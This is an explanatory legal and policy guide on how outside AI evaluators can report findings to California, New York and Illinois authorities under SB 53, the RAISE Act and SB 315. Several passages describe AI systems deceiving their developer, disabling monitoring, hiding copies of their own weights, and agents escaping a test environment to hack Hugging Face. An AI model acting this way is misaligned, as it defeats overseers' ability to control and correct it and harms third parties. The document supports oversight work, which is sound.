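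The same amendments gave the AI Office more to do by extending its supervision to AI systems. The Office can recover the full cost of enforcement from companies whose systems break the rules, but Articles 91 to 93 and 101 contain no similar provision for models. A difficult model evaluation could cost the Office more than a chatbot case, and the Office would be less likely to recover the money.

Extensive access is useful only if the AI Office has the people and equipment to use it. Testing a model's weights on the Commission's own computers would require costly hardware and very good security. Officials could avoid some of these requirements by working on the developer's infrastructure, but they would still need people who can design the tests and interpret the results. Hiring outside specialists, as the Commission did with METR, provides some of this expertise. The independence review will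 make it harder to hire them for tests of particular models, because the organisations with the most experience often have recent contracts with developers.

The AI Office will have to choose which cases to investigate, and it can more easily take up a finding that officials can check in an afternoon. An evaluator could send 20 prompts that reproduce the failure, along with the exact model version and settings and the number of successful attempts. For a result that took months, like the trial in finding C, the evaluator could suggest a smaller test that would show whether the full trial is worth repeating.

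## What can an evaluator report to California, and what can the state do?

Any evaluator can report a critical safety incident to California through an online portal at Cal OES. They don't need a professional connection to the developer or a product of their own, so reporting is open to more evaluators than in the EU. But the portal is only for incidents, and Cal OES can't fine a developer or stop a release. An evaluator with evidence that a developer misled the public or broke its own safety framework should go to the Attorney General, who can sue.

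### The Cal OES portal

The office's cybersecurity centre runs the portal. Members of the public and developers can use it to "confidentially submit" reports of critical safety incidents, according to the Cal OES web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Large developers also use it to send their regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally.

An incident report under section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, part of SB 53, needs only four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

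The reasons are the hardest item, because the evaluator has to match the facts to one of the four kinds of critical safety incident. For example, in the version of finding B where the model disguised its traffic, the evaluators would use this item to argue that the model had deceived its developer.

The question about internal use may also be hard to answer, because SB 53 doesn't define the term and a test by an outside organisation before release isn't clearly internal use by the developer. The evaluators could explain the arrangement in their description and let Cal OES decide.

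SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to accept test logs or other evidence with a report, so evaluators should say what evidence they have and how officials can get it. The reporter's name isn't among the four items, so anonymous reports may be possible. The portal's form may still ask for contact details, and without them officials can't ask the reporter questions.

### How Cal OES treats reports from the public

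| | Developer's report | Report from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Yes, for incidents involving its frontier models | No |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
| Review by Cal OES | Required | Optional |
| Public records requests | Exempt | Exempt |
| Yearly summary | Included | Included only if Cal OES reviewed the report |

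Cal OES "shall review" developers' reports but "may review" reports from the public. It can therefore leave an evaluator's report unread, and SB 53 doesn't require it to acknowledge the report or explain what it did.

The expert group that advised the governor on AI policy proposed accepting both mandatory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, quotes the group's argument that the combination produces the most evidence. The analysis doesn't explain why Cal OES may ignore the voluntary reports. One plausible reason is volume, since popular chatbots have many users and some will report trivial things. But the law doesn't distinguish those reports from a careful one by an evaluator such as METR, so Cal OES may ignore that too.

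Cal OES could fix this without new legislation by deciding to read every report from an established evaluation organisation. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), lists the sorting of incident information as one of the early choices that will affect how California manages AI risks for years.

Until then, an evaluator can make a review more likely by also notifying the developer. The 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and after receiving a clear written account, the developer will struggle to claim it didn't know. If the developer then reports the incident, Cal OES must review that report. If it doesn't, the evaluator's dated message is evidence that the developer violated SB 53 by failing to report. Even a researcher without a contract can send such a message, because the report a developer publishes with a new frontier model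 must include a way to contact the company.

A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury from a critical safety incident must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the committee's analysis, law enforcement can respond faster and more effectively than Cal OES, and the developer then still has 15 days to file its report with Cal OES. Evaluators have no such duty, but for the same reason, if they learn that someone is using a model to make a weapon, they should call the police before filing a report with Cal OES.

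A dangerous capability alone does not count as an incident under the emergency rule. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the AI law research institute LawAI, points out that the rule will usually apply only after some harm has occurred and more is imminent. The exception is deception of the developer.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so the public won't learn which models were involved (CalMatters, 2025). An evaluator may not be able to tell whether the figures include their own report.

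Reports from the public could become more important if Cal OES uses its power to recognise a federal reporting rule as a substitute for California's. The federal rule would have to be at least as strict, but it wouldn't have to require developers to notify California. A developer could then comply with SB 53 by reporting only to a federal body, and Cal OES might first hear of an incident from an outsider.

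### How confidential is a report?

Members of the public can't obtain a critical safety incident report through the California Public Records Act, whether a developer or an outsider submitted it. The Legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

The exemption covers reports "of a critical safety incident". If an evaluator reports a dangerous test result that doesn't meet that definition, a journalist could argue that the exemption doesn't apply. Other exemptions might still protect the report, but an evaluator can't be sure that a borderline report will stay secret.

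Cal OES may also pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, it must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, a list that doesn't mention the reporter's identity. The developer isn't a permitted recipient, but officials might contact it to check the facts and thereby reveal something about the source.

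Under SB 53, the Attorney General's separate yearly report on disclosures by developers' covered employees must not include anything that would compromise those employees' confidentiality. The law has no equivalent rule for members of the public in the Cal OES report, though anonymised totals are unlikely to identify anyone. The original report carries a greater risk of identification, so an evaluator who needs to stay anonymous should leave identifying details out of it.

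### Taking a violation to the Attorney General

Cal OES collects reports, but only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53. LawAI criticises this arrangement because Cal OES has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour. An earlier version of the bill, as described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, sent incident reports to the Attorney General, who could also have enforced the law. Cal OES can forward a report to the Attorney General but doesn't have to, so an evaluator whose report also shows a violation should send it to both offices.

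The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, from a large frontier developer that:

- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a false or misleading statement that SB 53 prohibits
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to follow its own safety framework.

For a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. The total could be higher if the company committed several violations, but SB 53 doesn't say how to count them. If a company repeats a misleading claim in three documents, a court would have to decide whether that is one violation or three.

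Smaller frontier developers face no such penalty. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two companies, OpenAI and xAI, that had trained a model large enough to make them frontier developers, and only OpenAI also met the revenue threshold. The list has probably grown since. An evaluator should check a company's revenue and training compute before relying on these penalties.

#### False or misleading statements

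Contracted evaluators are well placed to check a developer's published claims about their role in its risk assessments. Suppose a developer writes that outside experts thoroughly tested a model for hacking risks, but the only outside team had three days with an early version. Even if the team found nothing dangerous, it can show how limited its access was with its contract, access records and the model's version number.

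Researchers with public access to a model can test the developer's claims about its safeguards. If a developer says its model reliably refuses to help with nerve agents, and a researcher gets such help with a few simple prompts, the claim may be false. The researcher should send the developer the results, because a developer that then repeats the claim without investigating would have a weaker good-faith defence.

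#### Departures from the framework

SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of internal use, but it doesn't set a standard for any of them. Vague frameworks are therefore legally safer for companies, because a promise to "consider external testing where appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to get an outside test before every major release. This is a weakness in a law that depends on companies keeping their own promises.

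Developers can also change their frameworks, but they must publish any material change and the reason for it within 30 days. The framework on a company's website may therefore differ from the one that applied when it released a model. Evaluators should save a dated copy when they start a test. This would help if, for example, a company released a model without a promised safeguard, then removed the promise from its framework a week later.

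A developer that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. An evaluator who suspects that a redacted passage hides a broken promise can tell the Attorney General which passage to ask for.

SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal government body. A developer might use this exception as a defence, and outsiders may not know what the contract says.

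#### How to contact the office

SB 53 gives outsiders no dedicated channel to the Attorney General, but they can use the general complaint form on the office's website. The California Attorney General's Office's *Consumer Protection* page directs people to this form for ordinary complaints such as price gouging. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the office also runs a whistleblower hotline for reporting possible violations of state or federal law. The committee's description doesn't limit callers to employees, but the confidentiality rule refers to the caller's employer, which suggests that legislators had employees in mind.

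Officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review of a call, and they must refer the call to the appropriate authority. The hotline therefore offers some limited protection, although LawAI criticises the lack of confidentiality requirements in the state's external channels. The hotline may suit an individual contractor better than the online form, while an organisation willing to identify itself can write to the office and attach its evidence.

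A complaint should identify the provision of SB 53, quote the statement or promise, and explain in plain language how the evidence contradicts it. It should also state when the developer learned of the problem. Technical results need careful explanation because, as LawAI argues, both offices need more specialised expertise to assess AI risks. Cal OES may be gaining some of this expertise, since someone who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* now works there.

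The Attorney General doesn't have to act on a complaint or reply to it. The office's yearly reports, which begin in 2027, will include only disclosures from covered employees, so complaints from outside evaluators won't appear there.

### Using older laws against a developer

The Attorney General can also sue AI developers under laws that are much older than SB 53. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July attack in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state had said that the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

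Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation of the Unfair Competition Law from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. At that rate, 200 violations by each defendant would total $1 million, the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

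The court orders may matter more than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments. SB 53's enforcement section provides only penalties, so the older laws may give the Attorney General a better way to change how a company tests its models.

The suit also shows how safety evidence can support a deception case. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint cites OpenAI's own reports that internal agents could disable monitoring and that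 more capable models are harder to supervise. Outside evaluators' published findings could support a case in the same way.

Other evidence came from the investigation. According to Xinhua, the state claims that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The Attorney General had subpoenaed the company on 30 September. The office could probably subpoena an evaluation organisation too, which would help an evaluator whose confidentiality agreement allows disclosures required by law. By contrast, the European Commission can't use Article 91 of the AI Act to demand an evaluator's documents.

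OpenAI disputes the state's allegations. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

LawAI argued that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a catastrophic risk if the developer hasn't broken the law. This limitation may matter less if the court accepts the claim that unsafe testing is itself a public nuisance. An evaluator could then bring the Attorney General evidence of dangerous testing without finding a breach of SB 53. That evidence could still be hard to use before anyone has suffered harm, since the suit against OpenAI follows a real attack.

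The Attorney General could also argue that a smaller developer's breach of SB 53 is unfair competition, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful practices and SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws in place. The developer would reply that the Legislature deliberately limited SB 53's penalties to large companies.

Evaluators with relevant information can volunteer it without waiting for a subpoena. Bonta's office has asked anyone with information about the case to use its general online form, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

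### Why can't California block a release?

California's Legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk and required them to hire outside auditors. The Attorney General could have asked a court to intervene. A developer whose model caused certain harms, or an imminent threat to public safety, could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30% for repeat offences.

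Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. He also thought it applied strict rules to basic uses, and he wanted regulation to be based on evidence of what AI systems can do. He then asked experts to recommend a different approach, and SB 53 adopts part of their advice.

The experts argued for transparency because developers know more than anyone else about their models' risks. They compared this with the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. If developers have to disclose what they know, legislators have better evidence when deciding on stricter rules, and outsiders can check companies' claims.

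Ziosi calls this approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check those disclosures. This avoids writing into law detailed rules that may soon be out of date. However, SB 53 does not let Cal OES demand a developer's test data or test a model itself, though the EU's AI Office can do both. Much of the checking therefore depends on lawsuits by the Attorney General and on people outside the government.

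Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, a lead author of the expert group's report, told CalMatters that the law's effect would depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and their resources. His point is a fair defence of the approach only if the state provides those resources. Even a well-funded Cal OES could not order a developer to do anything about a dangerous model.

Critics argue that the Legislature gave up too much. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened the law. According to the committee's analysis, amendments made to address opponents' concerns removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. They also limited some kinds of critical safety incident to events that cause actual harm. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho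 that choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

A power to block releases wouldn't necessarily have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents escaped during a test. A broader definition of an incident would at least have required OpenAI to report it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company has asked for SB 53 to be changed so that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could bypass another company's security and compromise confidential information.

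Finding B is close to what OpenAI described. But a duty to monitor wouldn't by itself let evaluators report such events through the portal. The Legislature would also have to add these events to the definition of a critical safety incident.

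## What will New York accept from January 2027, and what can it do?

From 1 January 2027, anyone can report a critical safety incident to New York, which defines the term as narrowly as California does. Like California, New York can't block a release under its new law, the RAISE Act. But the Act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, sets higher penalties for repeat violations, and lets the DFS office write rules. The office could use that power to give evaluators a better reporting channel than the Act does.

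Many summaries still describe the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. Any summary that mentions "safety incidents" or penalties of $30 million is out of date.

### The reporting portal

The DFS office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). On 10 November 2026, the state opened a portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Members of the public will also be able to report suspected incidents to the office, but the Act doesn't require a way to do this before it takes effect.

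The office has begun to issue guidance. For example, large developers must send their summaries of internal-use risks within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The office had apparently not proposed any formal rules by the end of November, so it is unclear how it will treat an evaluator's report.

*Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires the public mechanism to ask for the same four items as California's. As in California, the office must review developers' reports but does not have to review the public's.

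Unlike Cal OES, the office "shall consider" sending incident reports to the Attorney General. This is a weak duty, because officials can still decide not to send a report. But they can't sensibly consider forwarding a report they haven't opened, so an evaluator could argue that the office has to read enough of each report to decide.

The office can also share reports with "other governmental entities", which include Cal OES and arguably the EU's AI Office. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Until they do, an evaluator should send the report to each authority separately.

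Incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law, even after the office shares them. But the Act requires a confidential submission method only for developers' internal-use summaries, and it doesn't require the office to protect the identity of a member of the public. An evaluator who needs anonymity is better off waiting to see what information the public form collects, or going to the Attorney General.

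The office had barely any staff of its own in autumn 2026. Its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, joined in September as deputy director for the RAISE Act, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that more staff would follow. Funding should be less of a problem than in California or the EU, because large developers must pay all the costs of administering the Act, in proportional shares. The office can therefore hire people to read outsiders' reports and charge the developers for it.

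A new state-backed centre at Binghamton University will also help the office review developers' safety frameworks and will evaluate advanced AI systems independently, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The centre's staff could check an evaluator's results on a released model, but would need the developer's cooperation for an unreleased one, because the Act doesn't give the state a right to test models.

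### The 72-hour deadline

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning facts that establish a "reasonable belief" that one has. The second condition is more useful to evaluators because it prevents a developer from delaying its report until it finishes investigating.

Suppose evaluators give a model ordinary programming work and find that it has disabled the developer's monitoring and hidden a copy of its own weights on another server. They send the developer the logs at 10 a.m. on a Monday. If the logs are clear enough, the developer has to report by 10 a.m. on Thursday, even if its engineers still disagree about the cause. It can amend the report later.

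The message to the developer should therefore cover every part of the legal definition. In this case, the evaluators would explain how the model deceived the developer, why the test wasn't designed to provoke deception, and how the behaviour increases catastrophic risk. If they leave out the increase in risk, the developer can plausibly say that it saw a fault but had no reason to believe the fault was a critical safety incident.

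New York has the same 24-hour rule as California for an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Infobae notes that alerting the police under that rule doesn't replace the 72-hour report to the state.

### Who enforces which duty?

The Attorney General enforces the duties that matter most to evaluators. The DFS office can penalize a company only over registration and fees, after notice and a hearing. The table follows the text of the March 2026 amendment, published by the New York State Senate.

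| Duty | Who has the duty | Who can penalise a breach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Send summaries of internal-use risks | Large frontier developers | Attorney General | The same |
| Publish a report with each new model | All frontier developers | Attorney General, but only against large ones | The same |
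| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Attorney General, but only against large ones | The same |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Attorney General, but only against large ones | The same |
| Register by filing an accurate disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | DFS office | $1,000 a day |
| Pay a share of the office's costs | Large frontier developers | DFS office | The amount owed |

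If a company publishes a misleading summary, fails to report an incident and breaks its own framework, the maximum penalty would be $7 million in New York, compared with $3 million in California. The New York figure assumes the court treats the second and third breaches as "subsequent" violations. The Act doesn't specify whether they count as subsequent if the company hasn't yet paid a penalty for the first.

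No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The office can't refuse a statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous, so this requirement is weaker than a licence. A company that never filed a statement would owe $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the smallest large developer's revenue. The Attorney General might also seek the higher penalties, since the statement is a document the Act requires companies to send.

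The office must publish a list of the large developers that have registered, which evaluators can use to check whether the Attorney General can seek penalties from a particular company. A company's absence from the list is weaker evidence, because the company may have failed to register.

Governor Hochul may ask for stronger powers. She said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. For now, neither the DFS office nor the Attorney General can use the RAISE Act to order a developer to withdraw a model or add a safeguard.

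### Taking a finding to the Attorney General

New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, already accepts reports about AI companies. On 17 September 2026, she urged AI workers to use her office's secure whistleblower portal. Her invitation also covers "others with information about possible violations", who can remain anonymous, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Our Town Downtown's *Prosecutors vs. AI* quotes James addressing "anyone with information" about AI technologies that break the law.

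This is probably the best New York route for most evaluators. It isn't restricted to critical safety incidents, and an organisation's employee can use it as easily as an individual contractor. Even a researcher with only public access can reasonably claim to be someone with information. But the complaint must concern a possible violation of the law, so a dangerous test result isn't enough by itself.

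The report can concern a violation of a law other than the RAISE Act. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* lists New York's data security law and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits hacking, among the laws James's office may use. In finding B from the earlier examples, a model broke into two real companies' servers during a test. The hacking law may cover the break-in even though it isn't a critical safety incident. But the evaluators should consult a lawyer before reporting it, because their own mistake gave the model internet access.

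The RAISE Act may also make a vague safety framework easier to challenge than in California. New York requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each of the ten required subjects. If a framework promises only to involve outside experts "where appropriate", an evaluator could argue that the document itself breaks the law, without having to show that the developer broke a promise. The Attorney General can seek a penalty for a document that doesn't comply.

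On 17 November, James announced a unit to lead her office's enforcement of the Act and provide technical expertise for other investigations (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026). The unit was still hiring lawyers ten days later (The Legal 500, *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States*, 2026). An evaluator who files early in 2027 should assume that the first reader won't be a specialist.

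The Attorney General doesn't have to act on a complaint, and an evaluator can't sue in her place because the RAISE Act creates no private right of action.

### Could the DFS office create a channel for evaluators?

The DFS office could probably create a channel for evaluators, though it couldn't make their reports as secure as incident reports. It may adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed" and may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. Cal OES has no such broad power, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*.

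The office could make some improvements without issuing a rule. The Act lists what the public form must include but doesn't forbid anything else, so the office could let evaluators identify themselves and upload test logs. It could also promise to review every report from an established evaluation organisation.

The office would find it harder to justify accepting reports of dangerous abilities that haven't caused an incident. The legislature's findings offer some support, because they describe incident reporting as a way to monitor advanced capabilities that may threaten the public. A developer could reply that the legislature replaced a wider definition of an incident in March 2026, so the office can't restore the earlier definition by rule. This is a strong objection to making developers report near misses, but a weaker one to a voluntary channel for outsiders, which would impose no duty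 on developers.

Reports made through such a channel might not stay confidential. The exemption from the public records law covers reports of critical safety incidents and internal-use risks, and the office probably can't extend it by rule to other reports. A report of a dangerous ability would therefore be no safer from disclosure than a borderline report in California.

A better option would be to require large developers to send the office their outside evaluators' full reports. Developers already have to publish a summary of how far such evaluators were involved, so this would be a modest addition. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar arrangement, but it covers only companies that sign it and applies only as far as confidentiality duties allow. A New York rule would bind every large developer, and because the developer would send the report, the evaluator wouldn't have to break a confidentiality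 agreement.

Developers could avoid the rule by asking for results in a meeting instead of in writing. The office could respond by requiring a written account of every outside test, signed by the people who ran it. Such a rule still couldn't protect an evaluator from retaliation, because the Act doesn't address retaliation.

Evaluators can also influence the office's yearly reports, which begin in 2028. Besides anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed, the office can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the Act. It could use evidence from outside tests to argue for a wider definition of an incident, even if none of the findings meets the current one.

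### What did earlier versions offer evaluators?

An early 2025 draft of the RAISE Act barred large developers from retaliating against employees who disclosed AI risks, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation per employee. It also required an independent audit, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*.

Legislators apparently removed the employee protections before Hochul signed the bill in December 2025. Public.Law's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the section headings of the version she signed, and none is about employees. Workers in New York still have the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law.

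It is less clear when the audit requirement disappeared. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed third-party audits among the requirements of the bill passed in June 2025, though news summaries sometimes rely on earlier drafts. The final Act only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks.

The March 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a "safety incident", which had covered some events that increased the risk of critical harm without causing any. It also removed a ban on releasing models that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", which eWeek listed among the bill's main requirements. In finding C, the evaluators' trial showed that a model gave far more help with biological weapons than its developer claimed. Under the ban, they could have argued that the release itself was illegal. Now they have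 to show that the developer's statement was false or misleading, or that the developer broke its own framework.

The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Morrison Foerster gives the old maximums as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, so the new ones are $1 million and $3 million. A large company might not change a release date to avoid even the old penalties, but they would have given it more reason to take an outside warning seriously.

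Hochul approved the bill on the condition that these changes be made, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In a memorandum quoted by DWT, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI* quotes her as also wanting "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind.

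Her first objection has some merit. Under the old definition, one kind of safety incident was a model acting autonomously in a way its user hadn't requested, and a programming assistant that edits the wrong file arguably does that. But the definition also required demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which would have excluded most trivial cases. Legislators could have clarified that requirement instead of replacing the whole definition.

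A common standard is a better reason for adopting California's definition, since companies can train their staff to recognise one set of incidents. But New York departed from California by keeping the 72-hour deadline, which was one of the most contentious points in the negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

The bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, presented the compromise as stronger than California's law. His announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, emphasises the new developer-funded office, its power to make rules and the more detailed safety plans. The legislature also found that voluntary disclosure had been too inconsistent to protect the public. These are good reasons to make developers disclose more, but they don't explain why outsiders should be able to report only a few kinds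 of event.

### Could the federal government override both states' laws?

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to override state AI laws by directing federal agencies to challenge those that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week later (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). A later White House policy framework also called for federal law to override state rules on AI development. After the March amendment, DWT described the New York and California laws as possible prime targets.

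An executive order can't repeal a state law, so it would take a court or Congress to displace these laws. Neither appears to have done so by late November 2026, when Crowell & Moring described them, together with a similar Illinois law, as a de facto national standard. The firm also noted that the majorities elected to the new Congress had promised federal AI legislation. Such legislation could set a minimum standard and let states go further, or it could replace their laws.

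If Congress overrode state rules on AI development, state law would no longer require developers to report incidents to either state or follow their frameworks. The two Attorneys General could no longer seek penalties for violations of those duties. The public reporting channels might remain, because they don't require developers to do anything, but officials could do little with the reports except pass them on.

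General laws against hacking and deception would be more likely to survive, depending on how Congress worded the override. California's suit against OpenAI relies on such laws. After an override, New York's whistleblower portal and California's general complaint form would be more useful to evaluators than the incident portals.

Congress could also create a federal duty to report incidents without overriding state laws. New York, like California, can accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule instead of its own. But in New York, a developer that chooses this option must send the DFS office a copy of each incident report when it sends the report to federal authorities. The office could then compare an evaluator's account with the developer's, which Cal OES might be unable to do.

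## Do laws on independent AI audits give auditors a way to report?

The three state laws of 2026 on independent AI audits don't give auditors their own way to report a developer. From 2028, Illinois will make large frontier developers hire an auditor every year and send the state a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Two California laws set standards for auditors but don't make anyone hire one. None of the three laws requires or expressly allows an auditor to tell a public body about a danger or a violation.

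| | Illinois, SB 315 | California, AB 1405 | California, SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be an auditor | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Anyone who registers and meets the independence rules | An auditor that the state has designated as expert in AI risks |
| Does a developer have to hire one? | Yes, every year, if it is large | No | No |
| What the auditor examines | Compliance with the rules on safety frameworks and public statements | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Risks from an AI system or model |
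| Who receives the findings | The developer, then the state and the public in redacted form | The developer | No rule |
| Clause on auditors reporting a developer to the state | None | None | None |
| Complaints about an auditor | No channel | Online channel, due by 2029 | No channel, but the state can end a designation |

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois SB 315 requires independent audits of large frontier developers. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It defines a large frontier developer and a critical safety incident the same way as the California and New York laws, but neither of those laws requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Legislators in both states dropped audits from earlier drafts. The Illinois audit requirement starts on 1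 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but they don't need a licence. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in an organisation like Apollo Research for the technical work. The developer can pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an organisation that already tests a developer's models for a fee could also audit that developer.

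Law firms disagree about whether the audit covers compliance with the whole Act, as Skadden says, or only with the section on safety frameworks, as DLA Piper (2026) says. The wording supports DLA Piper, because the audit concerns "the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10. The duties in that section, on frameworks, model reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements, are much the same as those in the California and New York laws. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in section 15, so an auditor apparently doesn't have to check whether the developer reported them all.

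Some evidence supports the broader reading. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own, but only if the federal law requires audits of incident reporting "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" those in Illinois. Legislators may therefore have thought that their own audit covered incident reporting. An auditor could avoid the uncertainty by agreeing with the developer in advance that the audit will cover it.

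Even on the narrow reading, the audit would cover finding C from the earlier examples, in which a developer's claim about biological weapons contradicts the results of the evaluators' trial. An auditor could read the developer's unredacted documents and see when the developer received the trial data. If the developer published the claim after that date, the auditor would have good grounds to record a breach of the ban on misleading statements.

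A danger that breaks no rule is harder to include in the audit report. Suppose a developer's framework allows the release of a model that gives moderate help with cyberattacks, and the auditor thinks this is reckless. If the developer followed its framework and described the risk honestly, the auditor has to report that the developer complied. The Illinois Act sets only the minimum contents of the report, so the auditor could add a warning but doesn't have to.

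### What reaches the state

The auditor gives the report to the developer, not to the state. The report must describe any material deviations from section 10, assess the developer's internal controls, explain the audit's methods and include the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must also send the redacted copy to both the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, the state's equivalent of Cal OES.

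This is a fairly reliable way for an auditor's findings to reach someone who can act on them. The Attorney General can seek penalties up to the same maximums as in New York, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. An audit report that describes such a failure therefore works almost like a complaint, although the auditor never contacts the Attorney General.

The redactions are a serious weakness because officials may not see the most dangerous findings. A developer can remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It makes sense to keep details of how a model helps with a pathogen out of a public document, but officials receive the same redacted copy. If they ask the developer for access to the report, the Act allows the developer to redact the same kinds of information.

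As in California, the developer must describe and justify each redaction, so officials at least know that something is missing. It must also keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. If the state obtains unredacted reports or auditors' working papers, the Act exempts them from public records requests. Legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some of these documents, perhaps through a lawsuit, but the Act doesn't give them a right to demand the documents.

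With yearly reports, the state may also learn of a problem months after the auditor does. If an auditor discovers in February that a developer released a model without a promised safeguard, and finishes the report in November, the state may not learn about the missing safeguard until December.

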